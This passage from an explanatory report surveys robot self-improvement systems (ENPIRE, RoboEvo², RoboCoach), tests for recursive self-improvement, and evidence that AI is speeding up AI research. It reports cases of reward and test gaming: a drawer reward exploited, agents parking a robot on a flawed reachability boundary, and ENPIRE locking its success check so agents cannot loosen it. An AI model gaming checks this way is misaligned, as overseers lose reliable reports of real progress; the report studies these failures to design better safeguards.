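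Training on unaided successes mostly teaches the policy what it can already do. The coach helped by producing successes the policy could not reach alone, and human corrections do the same in RECAP. This suggests that more hours of practice won't be enough if the robot keeps trying the same things.

### Scenes the robot cannot restore

FIND's tasks come in reversible pairs, but a robot can't undo squeezing an orange or breaking a glass. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not extend to tasks that leave nothing useful to do next. It also works only if the list of tasks covers the situations that arise.

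Some systems train separate recovery skills. In *Recova* (2026), the robot monitors its progress, tries a suitable recovery when something goes wrong, and checks that it can continue. If no recovery works, it asks a person for help, and that person's demonstration becomes training data. *FLARE* (2026) notes that demonstrations of successful tasks never show badly disrupted scenes. It uses an AI model to find the moment of failure in recordings, and people provide 10 to 20 demonstrations for each recovery skill, such as resetting a cup. Both systems need human work for each new kind of failure, but not for every failure.

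Automatic resets can also distort what the robot learns. Han and colleagues point out that a system that restores only convenient starting positions may keep practice running smoothly but leave out the situations where the policy needs improvement.

The main systems differ in what they still needed from people once practice had started:

| System | Human work during practice |
|---|---|
| *π*0.6* | Labelling and resetting; correcting some attempts |
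| Wang and colleagues | Taking over when a robot needed correction |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Labelling and resetting |
| Fang and colleagues | 30 rescues in 456 attempts |
| Guo and colleagues | Labelling and resetting the real attempts |

### Forgetting and hardware wear

Practicing one task can make a robot worse at another, which researchers call forgetting. It happens because training changes parameters that earlier skills depend on. For example, a robot that spends a week practicing making espresso might become worse at doing laundry.

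The systems here limit forgetting in different ways. RECAP trains a separate specialist for each task from the same pretrained model, so espresso practice can't affect the laundry specialist. FIND leaves its main policy unchanged, so that policy can't lose skills. Wang and colleagues mix old data with new and train on all eight tasks together. None of the eight scores fell during online practice, which is good evidence that these tasks did not interfere with each other, though the scores don't measure the policy's other skills.

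Evidence from longer sequences of tasks is mixed. Han and colleagues cite a simulated household benchmark, RoboCasa365, in which policies forgot earlier tasks as they learned new ones. They also cite a study in which pretrained VLAs resisted forgetting when training kept replaying old examples. A network can also lose its ability to learn, and one that has stopped changing will show no forgetting, so tests need to measure old and new tasks separately.

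The robot's body changes too. A worn gripper or a shifted camera can spoil a grasp that used to work, even if the policy hasn't changed. The fleet of 96 robots had a fault every 22 minutes on average, or about one per 35 robot-hours. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time because the other robots kept working, but a home robot has no others to carry on when it fails.

If a robot's success rate falls, its owner needs to know whether the policy or the hardware caused the drop. The owner can check by running an older saved policy on the same robot. If that version also does worse than it used to, the robot or its surroundings have probably changed, and more training may be the wrong fix.

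### Why these gains are at L1

All these systems meet the standard for L1 because their improvements last beyond a reset and help in later attempts. In RECAP and FIND, the signals that guide training also change. RECAP's value model learns from each round and marks new attempts differently, and FIND changes how often it practises each task. Both are still L1, because people wrote the advantage formula, the threshold rule and the formula for choosing tasks, and these stay the same throughout. Agents in a system called ENPIRE, by contrast, can edit the training code.

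VLAW is harder to classify. Its world model is part of the improver because it produces practice data, and it gets better as the policy collects more experience, so one could argue that the system is revising its own improver. Han and colleagues are stricter, and say that a policy and a world model that improve each other do not by themselves amount to a revised learning procedure. This seems reasonable for VLAW, because updating the world model is one of four steps that its designers set and the system can't change. Even on the looser reading, a claim to L3 would still require training fresh copies of the starting policy with the first and second versions of the world model and comparing how much each copy improves.

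## Agents that rewrite how a robot is trained

RECAP and FIND improved robots using rules that the systems couldn't change. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), recursive self-improvement in robots would begin when a system improves how it learns. To make this possible, researchers let a coding agent edit part of the training process. So far, agents have rewritten rewards, training code and the harness, the software around a model that holds its tools, skills, memory and recovery routines.

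### Eureka and the reward

The approach goes back to Eureka, which rewrote rewards in 2023. A reward is hard to get right because the policy learns whatever behavior maximizes it. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and the reward depends only on how close its hand is to the handle. The policy will learn to hold the hand next to the handle without opening the drawer. An engineer who noticed this would add a term for how far the drawer has moved.

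In Eureka, a language model writes the reward program in place of an engineer. A policy trains on that program in simulation, and the model revises the program after reading the training statistics. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE* that this loop depends on thousands of simulated attempts per minute. In a follow-up, DrEureka, the language model also chooses how much to vary the simulator's properties, but a policy runs on a real robot only after the revisions have stopped.

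Eureka is an example of L2, although its procedure for generating and selecting new rewards stays the same. Han and colleagues warn that a revised reward might count failures as successes. The score would then rise with no change in what the robot can do, so somebody has to measure the intended outcome separately.

### ENPIRE: building the test first

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley moved this kind of loop onto real robots. Their system, ENPIRE, has eight stations, each with two robot arms, a workstation and its own coding agent. The robots pushed a T-shaped block into a marked position (a standard test, Push-T), inserted pins into 4 mm holes, plugged a graphics processor into a motherboard, and cut the tail off a zip tie.

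A coding agent working on software can run a test in seconds and start again, but with a robot, someone has to judge the result and reset the scene. ENPIRE's first stage automates both jobs, with human help. People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the success check has to be. The agents then write the check and the reset programs, and revise them based on people's assessments. Fixed safety limits end any attempt in which the arm leaves its permitted range.

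The success check for pins combines the camera's view of the pin and hole with the depth of insertion and the force on the gripper. The check for zip ties uses two cameras, because a strap can look threaded from one side when it isn't.

The reset programs return the robot to the start of the hardest part of the task. For pins, the program picks one up and holds it over the hole. This concentrates practice on the hardest part, but it also means the success rate for pins covers only the insertion.

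After the first stage, the agents can use the reset and the success check but can't edit them. Otherwise, an agent told to reach 100% could do so by loosening the check.

### ENPIRE: rewriting the training code

In the second stage, the agents work without human intervention. For pin insertion, each agent is told to reach 50 successes in a row. The agent reads research papers and the logs of earlier attempts, decides what to try, edits the training code, trains a policy and tests it on the robot. It then studies the new logs and repeats the process. The agents share their code through Git, a system for tracking versions of programs, so an agent at one station can copy a training method that worked at another.

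The agents tried imitation learning, several kinds of reinforcement learning and combinations of the two. In one run on pin insertion, the largest highlighted gain came from adding a term that keeps reinforcement learning close to the demonstrated movements. This raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Later changes to the controller and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) added 1.3 and 0.9 points. The agents found and tested these ordinary engineering ideas without help.

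Agents can also combine a policy with programs. In simulation, one agent improved the GR00T model's results by using motion planning to place the gripper above an object before the model took over. The same method then worked on a real robot picking up scissors.

### What 99% means

ENPIRE's main result is a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. The robot can retry up to eight times, and the attempt counts as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is

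$$P = 1 - (1-p)^8$$

A robot that succeeds on 44% of its individual tries could score 99% if it gets eight independent tries at each task, because its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.56⁸. If the eight retries follow a first try, a 40% success rate is enough.

ENPIRE's retries are not independent, so 44% is not an estimate of how often its robots succeed on the first try. The robot observes each failure and may correct its aim, but a failure can also leave the pin at an awkward angle and make the next try harder. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that recovery matters in real use. This is reasonable for a pin, which survives several failed insertions, but less so for objects that a failed try could break.

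Meeting the target of 50 successes in a row is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A policy with a true success rate of 97% would meet it about one time in five, so agents that keep testing new policies until one passes will sometimes stop at one like this.

Push-T was much harder on a real robot than in simulation. In this experiment, the agents wrote control programs with rules for pushing the block instead of training a network. All three agents solved the simulated task. The GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agents reached 95% within about two hours, and the Kimi K2.6 agent took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to friction and movements that vary between trials and machines. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so a current agent might do better. Still, the result shows that an agent's success in simulation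 doesn't reliably predict its success on hardware.

### Eight robots are not eight times as fast

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether more robots, each with its own agent, would speed up the search:

| | One robot | Eight robots | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Rises from 5 to 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Rises from over 1.5 to about 5.3 hours |

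Eight robots cut the waiting time by a factor of about 2.5 but used more than three times as much robot time. Each robot was also idle for more of the time, because the agents had to read and summarise one another's work.

The use of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, grew even faster. Tokens used per minute rose roughly in proportion to fleet size up to four agents, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed for a successful policy also rose much more steeply than the time fell. A laboratory that needs results quickly might still accept this, but it can't expect each added robot to help as much as the last.

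### RoboEvo²: repairs become training data

ENPIRE develops a policy for one short task at a time. *RoboEvo²* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) improves a policy and its harness together over many tasks. The harness contains programs for skills such as grasping and placing, a memory of past repairs, and routing rules for choosing between a program and the policy.

In each round, the policy first attempts a set of tasks. When it fails, a coding agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra studies the images and movements and looks for a repair in three ways at once: writing a program, writing one with the help of a demonstration, and writing one that calls the policy for part of the task. The agent tests each repair from the point of failure or from a fresh start. If several work, the system keeps the one with the smoothest movement.

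Suppose the policy closes the gripper above a tub of cream cheese instead of around it. The agent might write a program that lowers the point of contact. If the program works, it can go into the harness as an improved grasping skill, and the recording of the successful attempt becomes training data for the policy.

The policy also learns from pairs of attempts that began in the same state, one where the original movement failed and one where the repaired movement worked. Training makes the repaired movement more likely relative to the failed one. After one round, a policy trained only to imitate successes reached 20.1%, while one that also learned from the pairs reached 32.1%.

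At the end of the round, the system compares the new policy and harness with the old ones and keeps an update only if it raises the success rate. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the tasks and object positions of an older one, the results were as follows:

| Round | Policy alone | Policy with harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.0% | 30.4% | 19.4 points |
| 1 | 32.1% | 46.1% | 14.0 points |
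| 2 | 42.8% | 62.9% | 20.1 points |
| 3 | 52.3% | 68.3% | 16.0 points |
| 4 | 65.6% | 82.6% | 17.0 points |
| 5 | 76.4% | 86.0% | 9.6 points |
| 6 | 76.8% | 86.8% | 10.0 points |
| 7 | 82.9% | 88.1% | 5.2 points |
| 8 | 84.1% | 90.5% | 6.4 points |

Two more runs of the whole process ended with the policy alone at 82.1% and 84.9%, so the improvement is repeatable. The tests used starting positions that were not in the training data, but the system had practised the tasks.

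The first five rounds added 65 points and the last three added 8. Some slowing is inevitable as a score nears 100%, but there is no sign in the results that improvement sped up. The coding agent's cost per round fell from $430.63 to $98.92, presumably because the policy had fewer failures for the agent to fix.

On a second simulated benchmark, RoboTwin, the system started from 2,500 demonstrations and collected 5,000 successful attempts of its own, and the policy reached a 77.5% success rate. With demonstrations alone, the policy reached 67.2% with 7,500 and 76.8% with 27,500. The 5,000 attempts, which were aimed at the policy's failures, apparently helped about as much as 25,000 additional demonstrations.

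Training on repairs can also damage older skills. RoboEvo² limits this by penalizing changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. The final policy succeeded 92.5% of the time on the original LIBERO tasks with the penalty, compared with 72.0% without it. The score on LIBERO-PRO was practically the same either way, so testing only the new tasks would not have revealed the loss.

### RoboEvo² on a real humanoid

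Liu and colleagues then moved the harness from RoboTwin to a Unitree G1-D humanoid, changing only the connections to the robot and its cameras. The tasks were to stack three bowls, move a block beside a container, put a toy in a drawer, and take a toy out and close the drawer.

The transferred programs succeeded in 47.5% of attempts, which was enough to collect ten successful recordings per task. These trained a first policy. When that policy failed, a person put the robot and objects back roughly as they had been just before the failure, and the agent searched for a repair. This added 20 recordings per task, for a total of 120. The final results, with ten trials per task, were:

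| Method | Successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|
| Programs from simulation | 19 (47.5%) |
| Policy trained on 200 human demonstrations | 32 (80%) |
| Policy trained on 120 self-collected recordings | 34 (85%) |
| The same policy with the harness | 38 (95%) |

The result supports the claim that the robot can reach about the same level with fewer recordings and nobody steering its arms, though a person still had to restore the scenes. The gap between 85% and 80% is only two trials, so it is not evidence that the robot's own recordings are better than human ones.

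### What RoboEvo² cannot change

Much of RoboEvo² stays the same however many rounds it runs. The coding agent can combine basic movements and perception tools in new ways but can't add to them. Liu and colleagues say the missing abilities include force-controlled contact and shifting an object within the hand. People also set the training formula, the success check, the rule for accepting updates and the instructions for finding repairs.

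The coding agent's own model doesn't improve either. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, in place of GPT-6 Astra, the policy reached 76.0% after eight rounds instead of 84.1%. About 8 points of the result therefore depend on an external model that RoboEvo² can't improve.

RoboEvo² changes its harness and keeps those changes for later rounds. The harness produces recordings used to train the next policy, so it is part of the improver as well as the learner. There is therefore a good case that RoboEvo² counts as L2.

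### PhysicalRSI 1.0 and RoboCoach

PhysicalRSI 1.0, which tops the RoboDojo leaderboard with 31%, keeps its foundation model frozen and edits only the harness. It generates candidate changes, tests them and passes the best on to the next version. Its leaderboard score can't show whether this is recursive self-improvement, as its name suggests. Han and colleagues argue that the important question is whether the inherited edits change how the robot does its tasks, how it learns later, or both.

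*RoboCoach* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses which skills a robot should practise, without changing the training rules. The robot has a separate policy for each basic skill, such as picking up or pressing. A world model simulates the robot attempting long tasks, and the software records the first step at which each attempt gets stuck. People then record demonstrations of the two steps that cause the most failures, and only the corresponding skills are retrained.

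With 150 extra demonstrations, RoboCoach raised a Franka robot arm's success rate on three tasks from 13.3% to 75.0%. When people spread the same number of demonstrations evenly and used them to train one shared set of parameters, the arm reached 30.0%. The two methods differ in both the choice of demonstrations and the part of the model that learns from them, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the world model. RoboCoach is at L1 because the world model stays frozen and people wrote the rule for choosing lessons.

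### A run of 123 rounds that failed

These results come from projects that worked. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes one that didn't. Coding agents spent several weeks trying to get a simulated mobile manipulator to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, moving anything already there to another shelf. They could write skills and task programs and install outside models. People could repair the harness but never write a skill. (Here the harness means the tests, the memory and the description of the robot, which the agents could not edit.)

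After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task. It also failed at a simpler one, putting an object in a cabinet. It sometimes got an object into the sink, but mostly by accidentally dropping it there.

The agents made one real discovery. The condiments started out of view, and nobody had told the agents. Once people corrected the test to report that the target wasn't visible, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. The robot could then find objects it had missed before.

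Most other improvements passed their tests without helping with the fridge. Wang gives three main reasons.

**The agents couldn't make up for the robot's limited understanding of what it saw.** Its vision software could find shelves but not tell which one was on top. The agents added geometric rules to work this out, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds and about 3,000 lines of code. A fairly small vision-language model identified the top shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. But the agents kept repairing the existing software, and turned to models of this kind only after a person suggested it. Even then, the robot's skills never called the new models.

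**Learning got stuck on the first steps.** The fridge task had about 15 steps. If an agent raises the success rate of one step by Δp, the success rate of the whole task rises by

$$\Delta S = a \cdot \Delta p \cdot b$$

where a is the chance of reaching that step and b is the chance of completing everything after it. Suppose a new grasp works 20 percentage points more often, but the robot reaches the grasp in 10% of attempts and finishes the later steps in 10% of the cases where the grasp works. The task's success rate rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2 points. The agents also see few grasps to learn from, because nine attempts in ten end earlier. In the experiment, more than half of the attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth. One improved grasp won its tests in unfamiliar scenes, but five more rounds went by without a single completed task.

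**A flawed test and false records misled the agents.** For much of the run, the software treated an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agents' approach skill learned to park the robot with the object exactly on the sphere's surface, where the test passed but the hand couldn't grasp it. The system's memory also recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had tried the models. Later agents read those records and didn't request the models again.

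People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every agent change that passed. The agents had diagnosed several of the faults but weren't allowed to fix them. Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck and that future systems should be able to improve their own tests, with safeguards.

This was a single run in one simulated kitchen, without a comparison system. People also changed the agents' model and repaired the harness during the run. Wang acknowledges that the run can't show whether a stronger agent would have succeeded. But the second problem seems fixable, because both successful systems have ways around it. ENPIRE's resets take the robot straight to the hardest step, and RoboEvo² can search for repairs from the point of failure.

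Other negative results support the same conclusion. Han and colleagues cite a study of autonomous data collection which shows that training a robot on more of its own experience doesn't necessarily work better than training it on more demonstrations. They also cite software agents that got worse as they tried to improve themselves.

### The test for improver gain

To test a claim to L3, researchers have to run the old and new improvers side by side. Han and colleagues define the gain from an improver φ as the learner's final performance minus its starting performance:

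$$G(\varphi) = J(x_{\text{final}}) - J(x_0)$$

J is performance on tests that neither improver has used, x₀ is the starting learner, and x_final is what that learner becomes after φ has spent a fixed budget on it. The improver gain is the difference between the new improver φ′ and the old one, averaged over repeated runs:

$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G(\varphi') - G(\varphi)\,]$$

In an invented example, two copies of a policy start with a 50% success rate. The old improver raises one copy to 65%, a gain of 15 points. The new improver raises the other to 72%, a gain of 22 points. ΔG is 22 − 15 = 7 points.

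ΔG can be positive even when both improvers lower the success rate. If the old one lowers it from 50% to 40% and the new one lowers it from 50% to 45%, ΔG is 5 points. Han and colleagues therefore also require the new improver's own gain to be positive.

The comparison needs several controls:

- Both copies must start with the same parameters, skills, stored data and tools. Otherwise a better learner can make its improver look good.
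- Both improvers must have the same limits on robot time, computing, human help and resets. Failed attempts count towards the budget.
- Researchers must freeze both improvers before the final comparison and keep the test results away from them.
- The tests should include older tasks, in case the new improver gains on new tasks by sacrificing them.
- Records must show that the system itself produced the new improver and went on to use it.

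The test also has two versions. In one, both improvers get the same recordings, so the result shows how well each uses data. In the other, each improver collects its own recordings, so the result also reflects how well it chooses what to practise.

Such a test takes a long time on real robots. Reliably telling a 65% success rate from a 72% one takes nearly 700 trials of each final policy. At two minutes per trial, testing both policies takes about 46 hours of robot time, not counting training. The test also needs more than one pair of policies, since one improver may have had a lucky training run.

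### Which systems reach L2 or L3

| System | What the system revises | What stays fixed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward programs | How it generates and selects rewards | L2 |
| ENPIRE | Training code | Reset, success check, safety limits, the agents' models | L2 |
| RoboEvo² | Skills, memory and routing rules that help produce training data | Basic movements, training formula, success check, the agent's model | L2 |
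| PhysicalRSI 1.0 | Harness | Foundation model | L2 if its edits shape later learning |
| RoboCoach | Skill policies | World model, rule for choosing lessons | L1 |
| Wang's system | Skills, task programs, perception models | Tests and the rules for accepting changes | L1 |

None of them reaches L3, though some come closer than others.

RoboCoach has roughly the right kind of comparison, between two procedures for improving a robot. If both versions started from 13.3%, the gains are 61.7 and 16.7 points, a difference of 45 points for the same number of demonstrations. But people designed the better procedure, so the result shows that one improver can be far better than another but doesn't show whether a robot can produce a better one.

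Eureka meets part of the standard if every policy starts untrained and gets the same amount of practice, because a better policy then means that the revised reward produced a larger gain from the same start. But Eureka revises its rewards in response to training results, so a fair comparison would need new training runs and separate tests. A better reward for opening drawers is also a very narrow improvement, since it doesn't help the system write a reward for folding towels.

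In ENPIRE, the rise in success from one training recipe to the next may not be improver gain, because the agents' instructions allow them to reuse trained policies and data from earlier experiments. A later recipe may do better because it started from a better policy. ENPIRE also had its agents write a summary of what they had learned from inserting pins, and agents with this summary later reached a high success rate with the graphics processor. To measure the summary's value, researchers would have to compare agents with and without it on the same budget.

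*RoboEvo²* includes the nearest thing to the full test. Its developers ran three rounds with the harness frozen and compared them with three rounds in which it could change. Both versions began with the same policy, at 11.0%:

| Gain for the policy alone | Frozen harness | Changing harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11.3 points | 21.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Round 2 | 6.2 points | 10.7 points | 4.5 points |
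| Round 3 | 5.1 points | 9.5 points | 4.4 points |
| Total | 22.6 points | 41.3 points | 18.7 points |

This is good evidence that repairing the harness helps, but weaker evidence that the repaired harness is a better improver. More than half of the difference appeared in the first round, when there were no earlier repairs to build on. The changing version had more successful recordings to train on in that round because the agent was fixing failures. If accumulated repairs made the improver steadily better, we might expect its advantage to grow, but it shrank after the first round and then stayed about the same. From the second round on, the two versions also had different starting points, because the changing version's policy was already stronger. The paper also doesn't report that the two versions had equal budgets, and searching for repairs takes extra computing and simulated attempts.

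A proper test would give one copy of the original policy to the original harness and another to the harness from round eight. Both harnesses would stay frozen for a round of training with equal budgets, followed by tests on tasks that neither had seen. All of this could run in simulation. The most expensive round reported in the paper cost about $431 in coding-agent fees, so an ordinary laboratory could easily afford a first test of L3.

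## What robot abilities show about how near recursive self-improvement is

Most robots still fail often in rooms that are new to them, and no robot system has shown that a revised improver works better than the old one. It is tempting to conclude that recursive self-improvement is a long way off. Written out, the argument is:

1. Robots still struggle with ordinary rooms.
2. Robots improve themselves only narrowly.
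3. RSI requires machines that cope with ordinary rooms and improve themselves broadly.
4. Therefore, RSI is far off.

Robots struggle with ordinary rooms, although Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes in September 2026. Most robot self-improvement is also narrow, but coding agents rewrote parts of the training process in ENPIRE and RoboEvo². It is hard to tell from robots' current limits how long those limits will last. Holson expected the hardest events in his challenges to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence completed most of the events within about three months.

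The weakest step in the argument is the inference from robot abilities to recursive self-improvement. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued in many talks that language models lack something basic, because a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher with hardly any practice, while a robot needs a great deal of training. But his conclusion is about human-level intelligence in general, and a system might speed up AI research without that intelligence. The New York Times made the opposite leap in 2009, from a robot that opened doors to machines that design smarter machines.

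### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer good at board games than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence gives the example of language models that solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

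The company offers two explanations. The first is that human ancestors had to handle objects every day but rarely had to do calculus, so evolution made people very good at physical tasks. Because these tasks feel easy, people underestimate how hard they are for a machine. The second is a lack of data. Nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because people already know how to do it and can't fully put it into words.

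In AI research, by contrast, programmers and scientists publish huge amounts of code and text, and a computer can often check whether a program works. A model can therefore learn a lot about research from existing records and get quick feedback on its own attempts. A robot's skill with its hands is thus a poor measure of how well AI can do research.

Clumsy robots are only weak evidence about how near RSI is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that RSI is near. Because of Moravec's paradox, they expect clumsy robots either way, with a probability of 90% if RSI is near and 95% if it is far off. Seeing clumsy robots should then lower their estimate only to about 49%.

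LeCun could reply that chores and research both require coping with the unexpected, so a failure at one may reveal a weakness at the other. Wang's fridge experiment gives this some support, since the agents kept repairing unsuitable vision software until a person suggested a different kind of model. But that failure is informative because it showed poor research judgement, which has little to do with the robot's grip. It therefore makes more sense to look at AI research directly.

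### AI research without hands

In the software route to recursive self-improvement, AI models improve the methods that produce the next models. A model proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and studies the result. If the change works, developers use it to train a better model, which can then propose further changes. This needs computing power and data but no robot, because people have already built the data centres.

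Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, including some that advanced the state of the art.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now. Researchers can make such estimates by combining the trend in a measure of capabilities, such as Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, with data on how much computing power each model used. They then work out statistically how much of the improvement came from using more computing power.

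"Algorithmic" progress can include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. This matters for recursive self-improvement because AI can write better filters for existing data but may not be able to produce all the new data it needs. The experiment was far smaller than leading companies' training runs, so the proportions may differ at their scale.

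### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and their risks. Lorica (2026) summarises the investigation, which ended in October, in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR studied the company's data on models, staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

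The estimate is very uncertain. The acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusions.

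Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is the central uncertainty, since a one-off doubling of speed would have much smaller consequences.

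Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that power also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

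L is the research labour of people and AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Doubling both doubles the pace. Doubling only the labour raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If both grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%. This would still be a large effect, but it would depend on a growing supply of chips.

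OpenAI has published another sign of acceleration, this one in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that errors on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The cause can't be determined from the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that three of four measures of capability had sped up by April, and attributes this earlier acceleration to a different cause, reasoning models.

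### Helping researchers without replacing them

An AI system could greatly help a research team and still be unable to replace it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But Binder describes current systems as "not close to AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder is a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving and has tried and failed to automate the job, though one person's failure is weak evidence about AI research.

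Poor judgement could hold back an AI system that does research, even if the system writes excellent code. It might recycle existing ideas, settle for its first attempt or overrate its own work. Overrating its work would be particularly serious for RSI, because the system might keep bad revisions, which would shape the next round of improvement.

AI speeds up research at Anthropic without replacing the researchers, perhaps because people supply any missing judgement while AI does much of the other work. On Han and colleagues' scale, AI is helping people revise the improver, which makes the company as a whole a better candidate for L2 than the model alone. This does not demonstrate L3, because METR compared Anthropic's progress over time and did not run the old and new research processes side by side.

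### Whether limited computing power stops the loop

Even excellent AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether software could keep improving faster and faster with an almost fixed supply of hardware. Davidson works at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. The answer in many models depends on a number called r:

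$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research inputs}}$$

If r is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, who can produce the next doubling. But new ideas also get harder to find. In a simple version of the model, these two effects combine to give

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

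T is the time that each doubling of efficiency takes. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take this long:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |

If r is 0.5, the feedback continues but progress slows down, while if r is 2, progress speeds up until it reaches a limit the formula leaves out, such as the maximum efficiency of an algorithm. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, based on estimates from past research, r could be below 1 but there is a good chance it is higher.

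These estimates may be too high, because companies were also buying more computing power during the period the estimates cover. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so they look better than they would have if computing power had stayed fixed. In an invented example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ calculations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ calculations, so the new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient.

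Davidson thinks this effect is small and unlikely to slow a software explosion much. But on these invented figures, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9. Even a modest correction can therefore matter if r is close to 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

Limited computing power for experiments may be a larger obstacle. By Greenblatt's formula, if that computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 1.46 times as much research, so r would have to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would bring the threshold back towards 1.

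Limited computing power could therefore cause a slowdown instead of an explosion, but the evidence doesn't establish that it will. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress may continue to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. None of this depends on whether robots can do household tasks.

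### The physical route

The physical route to recursive self-improvement is an economy in which machines build more machines, including the chips, power plants and robots needed for production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill, also of Forethought, argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that a factory can build a copy of itself without new ideas, which get harder to find.

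Binder estimates how fast such an economy could grow, starting from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that production needs no human labour and that the output goes into further production. With the production methods of 2017, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they are a small part of the total. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

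These growth rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Today's economy would first have to build the robots and the machines that make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

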